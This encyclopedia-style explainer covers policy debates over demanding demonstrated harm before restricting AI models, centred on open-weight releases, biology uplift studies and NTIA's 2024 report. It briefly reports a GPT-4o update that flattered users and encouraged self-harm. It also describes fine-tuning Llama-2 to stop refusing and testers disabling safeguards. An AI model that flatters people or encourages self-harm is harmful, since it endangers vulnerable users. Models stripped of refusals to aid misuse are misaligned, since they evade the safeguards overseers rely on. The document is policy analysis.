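# Demands for demonstrated real-world harm before restricting AI models

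## What it means to demand demonstrated harm first

Under the demonstrated-harm standard, a government or company may restrict an AI model only after there is positive evidence that the model adds to harm. The opposing rule, the precautionary standard, allows restriction until the model's developer or a tester has given good reason to think the model is safe. The two rules lead to different decisions only when the evidence is thin or mixed, as it usually is for new models and rare disasters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public open to serious harm.

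The same report finds that everyday harms such as AI-assisted scams and fake intimate images are well documented. The dispute over standards of evidence is mostly about catastrophic harm, meaning harm on the scale of mass casualties or lasting damage to society. People expect such harm to occur rarely, if at all.

### Open-weight and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an answer. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and users reach the model through an app or a programming interface that the developer can monitor, change or switch off. Many people call open-weight models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are, since most developers publish the weights but not the training data or training code.

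Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release the weights of a closed model later but cannot withdraw them once they are public. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases. After an update to the closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Users of an open-weight model can also leave out any filter that came with it, or fine-tune the model (train it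 further on their own data) until it stops refusing harmful requests, all without the developer seeing it.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so people will probably soon be able to download models that can do what the leading closed ones do now.

### Uplift, marginal risk and incidents

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. To measure it, researchers give one group the model and compare it with an internet-only control group, which can use the web but no AI model. Laws and treaties make it risky to run such studies on real weapons work, so biologists often substitute similar but harmless procedures, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. A small study can easily miss a large difference between the groups, so a null result, meaning no statistically significant difference, does not prove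 that the model provides no uplift.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools, such as web search or earlier models, already allow. A model may provide substantial uplift on a task but add little risk if few people want to attempt it or another barrier still blocks them. Marginal risk also depends on the baseline used for comparison. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases, each acceptable alone, can compound over successive releases. For example, if ten models in a row each raise an attacker's chance of success by a tenth relative to the previous model, the chance ends up about 2.6 times as high.

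An incident is a documented real event in which someone misused a model or a model contributed to harm. It does not need to have victims, so a failed attempt counts.

### Three versions of the demand

People who ask for evidence of harm mean different things by it, sometimes in the same sentence. The mildest demand is for measured uplift, usually from a controlled study of the kind just described. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, or NTIA, reasoned this way in 2024 when it wrote that no current model gave makers of chemical or biological weapons uplift over what the internet already offered. A stricter version requires observed misuse, meaning that someone has tried to do harm with the model. The strictest requires realised harm, with victims or losses that investigators can trace to the model's help.

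Requiring observed misuse rather than measured uplift means the evidence comes later. A laboratory can measure uplift before anyone outside the company has used the model, but evidence of misuse can appear only after outsiders have access, one of them misuses the model, and somebody notices. The developer of a closed model can detect misuse in its own logs, but the developer of an open-weight model has no such logs. The demand for observed misuse is therefore hardest to meet for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

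Demanding realised harm, rather than evidence of misuse, means waiting until an attempt succeeds and someone establishes that the model contributed. The extra delay is short for fraud, because attempts and losses are so common, but it could be very long for mass-casualty weapons. For illustration, if one attempt a year came to light and one in fifty succeeded, evidence of misuse would arrive after about a year on average, and evidence of harm after about fifty years.

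Evidence that meets a stricter version of the demand may not meet a weaker one. An incident can show that a model was misused without showing uplift, since the culprit may have got only what a search engine would have supplied. A careful advocate of the realised-harm version therefore wants evidence of harm and some reason to think it would not have happened without the model.

Public statements of the demand rarely specify which version they mean. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of July 2026 signed by more than 270 companies and organisations, favours "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", which on its face means realised harm. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted policymakers to understand AI's marginal risks before they departed from existing law, which is closer to measured uplift. *Pitfalls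 of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects his statement and several others to criticise them. The blogger Scott Alexander, who calls himself neutral on open weights, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) that he would wait for the "first foreshock" of a disaster, a small realised harm, and press for earlier action only where waiting would be too late. He applies this exception to a takeover by superintelligent AI but not to criminal hacking.

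### What counts as a restriction

"Restriction" is as loose a word as "evidence". NTIA's *Policy Approaches* includes bans on distributing weights, export controls, licences, staged release and prior official approval among its options. *Certified Safe* (2024) examines a demanding scheme that would require a company to get approval before developing a frontier model and again before deploying it. The main kinds of restriction differ a good deal in how much is lost if the fear behind them turns out to be groundless.

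| Restriction | What it requires | Cost if the fear was groundless |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory tests | The developer examines the model for dangerous capabilities before release and reports the results | Time and money |
| Required safeguards | The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, filters its inputs and outputs, or keeps dangerous material out of the training data | Some legitimate users meet refusals or a weaker model |
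| Limits on access | The developer admits vetted users only, or progressively larger groups | Outsiders wait or go without |
| Licence to release | A public authority approves the model first | Delay, and an advantage for firms that can afford the process |
| Ban on publishing weights | Nobody may distribute the weights | The loss of research, local use and competition that need the weights |

A weak warning sign can justify a cheap measure but not an expensive one. In the simplest calculation, a restriction is worth having when p × r × H is greater than C, where p is the probability that the model adds the danger, H is the harm to expect if it does, r is the share of that harm the restriction would prevent, and C is what the restriction costs. The evidence therefore has to raise p above C/(rH). If a ban costs a hundred times as much as a safeguard and prevents the same share of the harm,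 p must be a hundred times as high to justify the ban. If people can get an equivalent model from abroad, r falls towards zero and no evidence of danger is enough to justify a restriction.

Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, argue that nobody can fill in this formula meaningfully, because no past data exist to calibrate estimates of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI. But many people reason along similar lines without writing the formula down. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence specifically where policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". In AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentator argued that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on evidence that meets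 a minimum threshold of confidence. The commentator would still accept, if necessary, a law requiring developers to obtain outside evaluations before release and share the findings with government institutes.

Dries Buytaert, who created the web-publishing software Drupal, takes a similar position. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), he supports testing duties for model developers but sets a stricter standard for blocking a release. He would first want a government to have clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other existing tools already do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger rather than move the model to another country or website. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, but he thought it was only a matter of time before one did.

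Separating tests from bans has a weakness. A 2026 opinion piece in Tech Policy Press argues that mandatory safety reviews are ineffective unless models that fail them are banned. A test prevents nothing by itself, so in the formula r is zero until somebody acts on the result. Someone who accepts compulsory tests but rejects every measure that might follow a bad result has therefore accepted rather little.

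A government worried about an open-weight model also has fewer of the moderate options in the middle of the table than one worried about a closed model. Access limits end when the weights are published, and a determined user can remove most safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can resist malicious fine-tuning ten times as effectively as defences added after training, though it may weaken useful abilities. Developers can also release a model in stages before publishing its weights. The shortage of moderate options is partly why people arguing about open-weight models move so quickly from tests to bans.

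### One model, one ambiguous result

In a hypothetical case, a tester evaluates a finished open-weight model before its release. The tester recruits 100 novices and gives them a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in making a biological weapon. Fifty may use the model, and the other fifty, the control group, may use only the internet. Six people (12%) succeed with the model and three (6%) succeed without it.

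The success rate doubled, but the numbers were tiny. The standard error of the difference is about 5.7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5 points below zero to 17 above, which makes this a null result. It is consistent with the model slightly hindering novices or raising their success rate from 6% to 23%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6% to 12%, the tester would have needed roughly 350 people in each group.

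The two standards differ in who loses when the evidence, here a study of a hundred people, is inconclusive. Under the demonstrated-harm standard, the developer may publish, because nobody has shown uplift, let alone misuse or harm, and anyone who wants the model held back must produce stronger evidence. Under the precautionary standard, the authorities may hold the weights back, because the study cannot exclude a fourfold increase and so gives no good reason to think the model is safe. The developer can then pay for a larger study or change the model.

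Releasing a model that turns out to help attackers puts it into circulation permanently. Withholding one that doesn't deprives researchers, small firms and security teams of a useful tool, but the developer can correct that mistake by publishing the model later. Tse and colleagues describe the benefits of openness at length, but conclude from this asymmetry that the threshold at which test results trigger concern should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) apply the precautionary standard in *Beyond the Binary*. They argue that developers should open an advanced model only if there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks, and that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety.

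*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) distinguishes a strong and a weak reading of precaution in law. Under the strong reading, the burden of proof shifts to the developer, who probably holds most of the relevant information. Under the weak reading, uncertainty permits but does not require a government to regulate, so it may still allow a model's release.

Real companies have faced similar results. In 2025 OpenAI activated extra safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking while conceding that it lacked "definitive evidence" of danger. Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had crossed a threshold for weapons-related knowledge. Both companies still released their models with the added safeguards, a compromise that depended on keeping the weights private.

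### Who makes the demand, and why

People demand demonstrated harm for different reasons, and even critics of the demand, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, caution against treating them as one camp. Open-weight advocates are the largest group. The signatories of the letter that Microsoft published include Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Mozilla and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open weights. They stress that openness lets startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, customers keep control of their data, and outsiders look for flaws. Many advocates also fear regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the established firms they were supposed to restrain. Buytaert, for example, worries about requirements that only the largest laboratories can satisfy. Some appeal to earlier technologies. The signatories recall that open-source software grew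 up despite a belief that only tight company control would advance the field, and the AI Frontiers commentator doubts that the public would have accepted limits on electricity or the web without compelling evidence of harm. Among policymakers, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and Representative Zoe Lofgren both cited the need for empirical evidence when they opposed a state AI safety bill in 2024. Sceptics of biological risk argue more specifically that, whatever a chatbot can explain, a novice who wants a weapon still has to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand.

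## The first biology studies and the claim that it is all online already

Sceptics of biological risk often add a simpler argument to the one about laboratory work. If everything a chatbot can tell a would-be attacker is already on the web, the chatbot's marginal risk is zero. People began making this argument in 2023 in response to two alarming papers from a group around Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Two controlled studies strengthened it in January 2024 by finding no statistically significant advantage for people who used a chatbot to plan a biological attack.

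### The alarms of 2023

Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, reported on an hour-long class exercise at MIT. Three groups of three or four people with no scientific background asked chatbots such as GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses, outlined how scientists make viruses from synthetic DNA, pointed to published protocols, and noted that people without the skills could pay others to do the work. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic viruses widely accessible as soon as scientists had credibly identified any. They acknowledged that the chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process, and that none of the four viruses was especially likely to start a pandemic. They called the work a qualitative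 classroom exercise rather than a rigorous experiment.

That October, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) studied open-weight models in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* They gave 17 people, from complete novices to graduate students in biology, one to three hours to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. They chose a virus to which most people now have some immunity. Participants put openly malicious requests to two versions of Llama-2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Meta's own version nearly always refused, while the other, which a developer had fine-tuned for about $200 to stop refusing, nearly always tried to help. No participant collected all the necessary information, though one came very close.

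Gopal and colleagues wrote that the models of the day were arguably not yet too dangerous to release, but that future ones would be. They said releasing the weights of those models would spread the ability to make biological weapons, however good the built-in safeguards were. They wanted developers who release weights to be liable for any catastrophe that follows and to carry insurance against it, but they did not ask for a ban.

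Neither experiment had an internet-only control group. Participants in both could also search the web, so nobody could tell how much they had learned from the chatbots. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn raised this problem in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), an essay that checks every citation on biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The policy paper argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to open-source. 1a3orn found that the only published experimental support it cited for biological risk was the MIT class exercise. The other citations were background material, hedged speculation, and statements from AI companies that had not released their data.

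1a3orn proposed two tests that any argument for restricting open models on biological grounds should pass. The principle of substitution requires evidence that the model provides information people cannot easily get elsewhere. The blocker principle requires evidence that lack of such information is what stops people from making weapons. If missing knowledge accounts for 0.1% of the difficulty, a model can remove only that 0.1%.

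Gopal and colleagues answered the substitution test by arguing that chatbots save people from combing through many pages, simplify what they find, and help them judge quickly whether an idea is feasible. They claimed that this ease changes what people attempt, not that chatbots provide information nobody could otherwise obtain. 1a3orn replied by imagining a world in which web search arrived only in 2020. Worried biologists there could say the same about Google, yet few people would think it a sufficient reason to outlaw search engines. This is a good reply to a ban justified by ease alone, but it does not show that ease makes no difference. A good search engine presumably did make some difference to people with bad intentions.

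In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, one of Gopal's co-authors accepted some of the criticism as justified. The team had considered a control group and decided against it. Other commenters pointed out that the policy paper expressly did not claim that existing models were too risky, so evidence about the models of 2023 could not refute it. An employee of SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind both experiments, said that people in the field hold some evidence they consider too dangerous to publish, such as realistic routes by which a non-expert might succeed. 1a3orn answered that anyone who asks for laws based on secret evidence must be "absolutely above reproach" in reasoning, funding and bias. Meeting a strict demand for public evidence could be dangerous, since the most convincing demonstration could itself be a set of instructions for causing harm. But outsiders cannot check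 secret evidence, and the SecureBio employee conceded that someone who has misread a secret example is still wrong.

### Two controlled studies

RAND, an American research organisation, added the missing comparison with the internet alone. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams of three researchers play malicious groups and plan a biological attack. The four scenarios had attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams had the internet plus one of two chatbots. Teams had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member. Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

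None of the plans was good enough to work, and the chatbot teams' plans averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for the internet-only teams. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64). If the chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Teams using one chatbot did slightly better than the internet-only teams, while teams using the other did somewhat worse.

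Twelve teams is a small sample. RAND's figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to about 0.8 points better. The results make a large benefit unlikely but do not rule out a moderate one. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a difference as small as the one they observed.

In the chat logs, one chatbot refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. The study therefore measured the chatbots' safeguards as well as their knowledge, and Mouton and colleagues did not test any model without safeguards, such as a modified open-weight one. They wrote that attack planning was beyond the abilities of the chatbots available in summer 2023, but also that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

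OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) appeared a few days later. It tested 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The students used the public version of GPT-4, while the biologists used a special version that did not refuse requests. Participants worked alone for up to five hours and wrote answers to five tasks, one for each stage of an attack, from choosing an agent to releasing it. Biosecurity specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

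GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. Participants with GPT-4 worked no faster and did not find the tasks easier. OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant, because it had applied a stricter threshold to account for making many comparisons. According to a footnote, the gain in accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had looked only at total accuracy, so the null result depended partly on how many outcomes the company chose to measure. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the score that OpenAI treated as a cause for concern, compared with one of the 25 without it. Like the result of the hypothetical study of 100 novices in the previous section, this difference is compatible with either no effect or a large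 one.

OpenAI took the results as a sign that its unrestricted GPT-4 may help experts get dangerous information. It also questioned the usual statistical test. Scientists set thresholds to avoid reporting effects that do not exist, but in a warning system a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *When looked at carefully, OpenAI's new study on GPT-4 and bioweapons is deeply worrisome* (2024), objected that real attackers could work in groups, take their time and learn by trial and error, and that a reassuring result for GPT-4 would provide no evidence about GPT-5.

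### How the results travelled

Both organisations described their findings fairly carefully, but their readers often overstated them. The LessWrong post *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks* turned "not significant" into "no effect" in its title, and DeepLearning.AI's *Study finds GPT-4 no more risky than online search in aiding bioweapon development* did much the same. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks* was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who had earlier passed on alarming claims and felt obliged to publicise the negative result too. The post warned that the outcome was sensitive to who was in each team, but its title still overstated the finding. Semafor's *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* emphasised the slight increase instead, and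 relayed another outlet's suspicion that OpenAI wanted to calm lawmakers.

In the same month the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon because they offered nothing beyond what was already on the internet. A blogger had made the same argument earlier.

At the end of the year, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) made the fullest statement of the sceptical case in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They reviewed the MIT class exercise, the RAND and OpenAI studies, and a short report from Anthropic of "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 models. The thirteen authors included staff of Cohere and Mistral AI, which release open-weight models, but also Stephen Casper, who soon afterwards criticised demands for evidence in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They found no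 good evidence that the language models then available made an attack more likely than internet access already did. They also noted that the evidence was narrow, because the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had worked on three of the four studies. They went beyond their sources in stating that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase in risk. RAND had found a small decrease, and Anthropic had not reported whether its increase was significant.

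Peppin and colleagues mainly argue that an attacker has to complete what they call the whole chain to cause harm: form a plan, acquire materials, make the agent, test it and spread it. They argue that information matters mostly at the start, and they knew of no study that measured how a chatbot's information affected the later steps. They therefore asked researchers to study the entire chain, and to pay more attention to specialised biological models than to general chatbots. However, they thought the specialised models of the time were too unreliable, and too dependent on expert users, to pose much immediate danger.

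They called it irresponsible to dismiss the biological risk from AI, and described the danger as a future one. But they opened their conclusion with Carl Sagan's maxim that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", which puts the burden of proof on the people who are worried. The maxim may not fit here. Mass death from an engineered virus would be extraordinary, but it is a fairly ordinary claim that a patient expert tutor helps students with bad intentions as well as those with good ones.

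### Taking the claim apart

The claim that "it is all online" is well supported if it means that the information exists on the web, and fairly well supported if it means that an attacker can find it. An attacker who finds the information may still fail to understand it, adapt it to his own problem, or carry out the lab work, and there is much less support for the claim that being online is enough for these later steps.

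Both sides generally agree that most of the information is online. Gopal and colleagues wrote that published sources were enough to map several routes to the 1918 virus. Mouton and colleagues found that the four chatbot conversations they considered most troubling in their study generally mirrored public material, some of it on the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The main dissenter, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that certain steps required knowledge "that cannot be found on Google or in textbooks", and that models could already fill in some of them, though incompletely and unreliably. Anthropic did not publish the evidence for this, so outsiders could not check it.

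Gopal and colleagues thought that the scientific literature did not yet describe any virus particularly likely to cause a new pandemic, apart from smallpox, which is very hard to obtain. This is a reason to worry less about a chatbot that summarises the literature. But if a model helped to design something worse than the literature describes, it would be false to reply that the information was already online.

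The sceptics have decent evidence that the information is easy to find. OpenAI went through its participants' search histories and concluded that step-by-step protocols were easier to find than it had expected, even for quite dangerous agents. Participants with GPT-4 also did not finish sooner, as they should have if it were much better than a search engine at locating such protocols. But all these participants had studied some biology, and OpenAI admitted that its students were more educated than it had intended. People who already know the vocabulary are good at searching, so someone who does not know what to type may gain more from a chatbot. Neither controlled study was designed to test this.

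Publicly available information can still be useless to most people. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a journalist with a doctorate in neuroscience describes looking up a familiar protein in a free online database and understanding little of the results. Jonas Sandbrink, in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), argued that chatbots, unlike search engines, can combine sources and tailor explanations to what the user already knows. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose weapons programme may have failed partly because its chief scientist, a trained virologist, misunderstood a basic point about the agent he was working with, even though the relevant textbooks existed. Sandbrink left open how much better chatbots were than search engines at teaching.

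RAND's study offers a little evidence on this, mostly on the sceptics' side. Mouton and colleagues added three extra teams to the twelve main ones and gave all three access to a chatbot. Two had almost no experience with biology or chatbots, and their plans came last and third from last among the fifteen. The other extra team knew chatbots well but lacked a background in biology or military planning, and it scored highest of all. Its success came from careful reading of the scientific literature and hardly at all from the chatbot. However, fewer experts scored its plan, and its score did not go through the joint discussion that lowered the others by about half a point. Three teams are too few to settle the matter, but these results are what one would expect if the chatbots of 2023 were mediocre at teaching.

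The claim that it is all online already is weakest when people need to fit information to their own problem. A chatbot can try to point out what is wrong with a reader's plan, which a web page cannot do. One commenter on *Propaganda or Science* compared this to building a custom web application, where everything one needs to learn is online but asking ChatGPT to write the application is far quicker. RAND's study came closest to testing this for biology, since its teams had to produce one coherent plan for a particular scenario. The chatbots did not help, but the obstacles were their refusals and unreliability, which can change from one model to the next and do not depend on what is online. OpenAI's study was a weaker test because participants never had to make the pieces fit together. The company had based each of the five tasks on a different agent to avoid teaching anyone a complete method.

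Sceptics' strongest argument is that laboratory skill is the real barrier, but this differs from the claim that it is all online already. That claim implies that a model adds no information, whereas the argument about skill implies that more information would not help much, whatever its source. The argument about skill could hold even if chatbots became much better teachers than the web. OpenAI leaned towards it, reasoning that dangerous instructions are easy to find online yet bioterrorism has been rare, so access to a laboratory and expertise in using it are probably the tighter bottleneck. Peppin and colleagues add the tacit knowledge that scientists gain only through practice. They also quote OpenAI's assessment that its later o1 models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but could not replace the hands-on skill that non-experts lack.

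This reply applies only to novices. Someone who already has the skill faces a lower barrier, and in OpenAI's study the experts gained more from GPT-4 than the students did. The experts, unlike the students, used a version that did not refuse requests, so it is unclear whether that or their expertise explains the difference. Both sides cite the same rough estimate, which goes back to Esvelt, of how many people have the relevant skills, but Gopal and colleagues write "as many as 30,000" and Peppin and colleagues write "only 30,000". An attacker also does not need every skill personally. Soice and colleagues worried about people hiring a laboratory under false pretences, and proposed that such laboratories check the samples customers send them.

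A model might also teach some of the skill, for example by helping a beginner work out why an experiment failed. In 2024 this was an open question, because nobody in the RAND or OpenAI studies did any laboratory work. The sceptics had good reasons, from the history of weapons programmes, to think that skill would remain a barrier, but they had no measurement of how far a chatbot could lower it. On this point they relied on plausible reasoning, as did the people who raised alarms in 2023. The first sizeable test was the 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices.

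The planning results are also out of date. OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, without web browsing or other tools. RAND's two unnamed chatbots and Llama 2 date from the same summer. Developers replaced all of these models long ago. Mouton and colleagues said they could not tell whether attack planning was just beyond the chatbots' abilities or far beyond them, and Peppin and colleagues drew no conclusions about future models. Citing these studies as evidence that chatbots add nothing to the web therefore goes beyond what the researchers claimed. In newer tests of written work, people did better with AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported large gains for novices using chatbots. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, biologists with doctorates scored significantly higher on planning tasks with AI than with the internet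 alone (0.64 against 0.37, where 1 is a perfect score), though even the best plans were not fully viable.

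## The 2024 US report that found too little evidence to restrict open weights

After the first biology studies, the US government still had little evidence on which to base policy. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden had told the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful AI models with published weights and recommend what, if anything, the government should do about them. The department's report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), came out in July 2024 after 332 public comments.

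### A finding with two halves

NTIA considered three options for the government: restrict the publication of weights, monitor the field and build up the capacity to respond, or accept and promote openness. It chose monitoring, having found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate at the time or that they never would be.

The report argued in part that a ban would make better evidence harder to gather, because researchers and regulators need the weights for some kinds of examination. This is a fair point about research, but it treats publication as a sort of experiment, and nobody can stop it if it goes badly.

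The first half of the finding was repeated more widely than the second. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, summarised it as insufficient evidence to justify restrictions. The Associated Press, in a story carried by PBS, reported that there was no need for restrictions right now. Both summaries are accurate but incomplete, since evidence too weak to justify a ban does not show that a ban is unnecessary. NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, stressed in a press release that the agency also wanted "more active monitoring of risks".

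The executive order also required the agency to assess only models with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights), and NTIA set the threshold at 10 billion. The agency acknowledged that size was a poor guide to capability, since Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on a number of tests. It also noted that people were making sexual images of children and fake intimate images of adults with models well below the threshold. Some of the best-documented harm from open models therefore came from models formally outside the scope.

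### Six steps for judging marginal risk

NTIA assessed marginal risk rather than overall risk, and drew on *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Most of the paper's 25 authors worked at universities, but some worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. The authors proposed six steps for judging a particular kind of misuse, adapted from a computer security method in which analysts ask who might attack a system and how.

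One of their worked examples is automated vulnerability detection, in which software searches other software for security flaws. Attackers can exploit the flaws it finds, and defenders can fix them.

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to states.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had free tools for finding flaws, including programs that bombard software with unusual inputs until something breaks. They also need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
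3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with an open model. Criminals advertised such tools, but it was unclear whether open models powered them. Nor would a closed model clearly have been safer, because its operator cannot easily tell an attacker looking for flaws from a defender doing the same.
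5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk. Researchers had already used language models to improve a popular flaw-finding tool, and Google was using them to explain what malicious software does.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models do not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

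They concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time. Under the sixth step, the analysis must be redone if attackers get better tools than defenders, or if defenders are slow to repair the flaws those tools find.

The same steps led to the opposite conclusion for fake intimate images. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but once somebody has fine-tuned an open image model on pictures of a particular person, people without any skill can produce them. The models run on ordinary laptops, users can remove the safeguards, and there were already real victims. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and the defences weak. Because it was too late to stop the underlying models from spreading, they favoured action against the fine-tuned versions and the images.

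Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps, and found six of them incomplete. One was the 2023 experiment in which volunteers questioned Llama 2 about the 1918 influenza virus. An incomplete study was not necessarily flawed, they wrote, but it could not show on its own that open models had increased the risk to society. They concluded that research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse. That does not mean the risk is low, although headline writers read the RAND and OpenAI studies that way. Kapoor and colleagues called the risk low for vulnerability detection because they had worked through the steps for it, and they made no such finding for biological weapons.

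In 2026, Casper and colleagues still considered it unclear how much risk open-weight models would add beyond that of closed ones. Tse and colleagues complain that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

The six steps do not determine whether to restrict models while the research is insufficient. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot weigh benefits against risks and does not cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. But they take a side in their advice to policymakers, suggesting that they consider further intervention once the uncertainty has shrunk, if the marginal risk then proves large enough to worry about. Someone could accept every step of the framework without accepting this advice, which is the mildest version of the demonstrated-harm standard.

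### Compared with what?

Marginal risk has three obvious baselines. Comparing a new open model with web search shows what AI adds. Comparing it with closed models shows what publishing the weights adds. Comparing it with the last open release shows what this model adds to what people can already download.

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than for smaller models and other technologies such as search engines, and greater than for the open models already in circulation. This is a demanding test. Suppose 6% of novices complete a dangerous task with web search, 12% with a new open model, and 12% with a closed model that anyone can use. The open model doubles the success rate but has no marginal risk by NTIA's definition, because the closed model does the same. NTIA admitted that risks meeting all three conditions were hard to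 assess on the evidence it had. It also warned that releasing an unsafe open model is not wise just because other systems are equally unsafe, and that governments should manage the risks of both.

Comparing open models with closed ones is complicated because developers can restrict what people do with a closed model. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well a Chinese open-weight model could turn known software flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, while three closed American models scored 38% to 57%. But CAISI had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public versions have those safeguards on. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks of this kind that CAISI used to check for refusals. An open model can therefore be less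 capable than closed models but more useful to an attacker in practice. However, people do get around the safeguards of closed models, which is why Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe.

OpenAI also looked at marginal risk when it prepared its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company put more emphasis than in earlier releases on how much the model would add to the harm people could do with existing technology, because a developer can do so little after publishing the weights. It used both open and closed models as baselines, including the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b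 scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and other leading open models did about as well. The best models were all within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. On this test, gpt-oss-120b therefore added little to what people could already do with downloadable models, which were already nearly as good as experts.

### Ten small increases

Judging each model only against the last open release creates the moving-baseline problem. No single release looks bad, but the increases in risk compound, as in the earlier example of ten models that each raise it by a tenth.

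| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the level before the first release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 21% |
| 5 | 10% | 61% |
| 8 | 10% | 114% |
| 10 | 10% | 159% |

A regulator who blocks only releases that add more than 20% never acts, although the risk has more than doubled by the eighth release.

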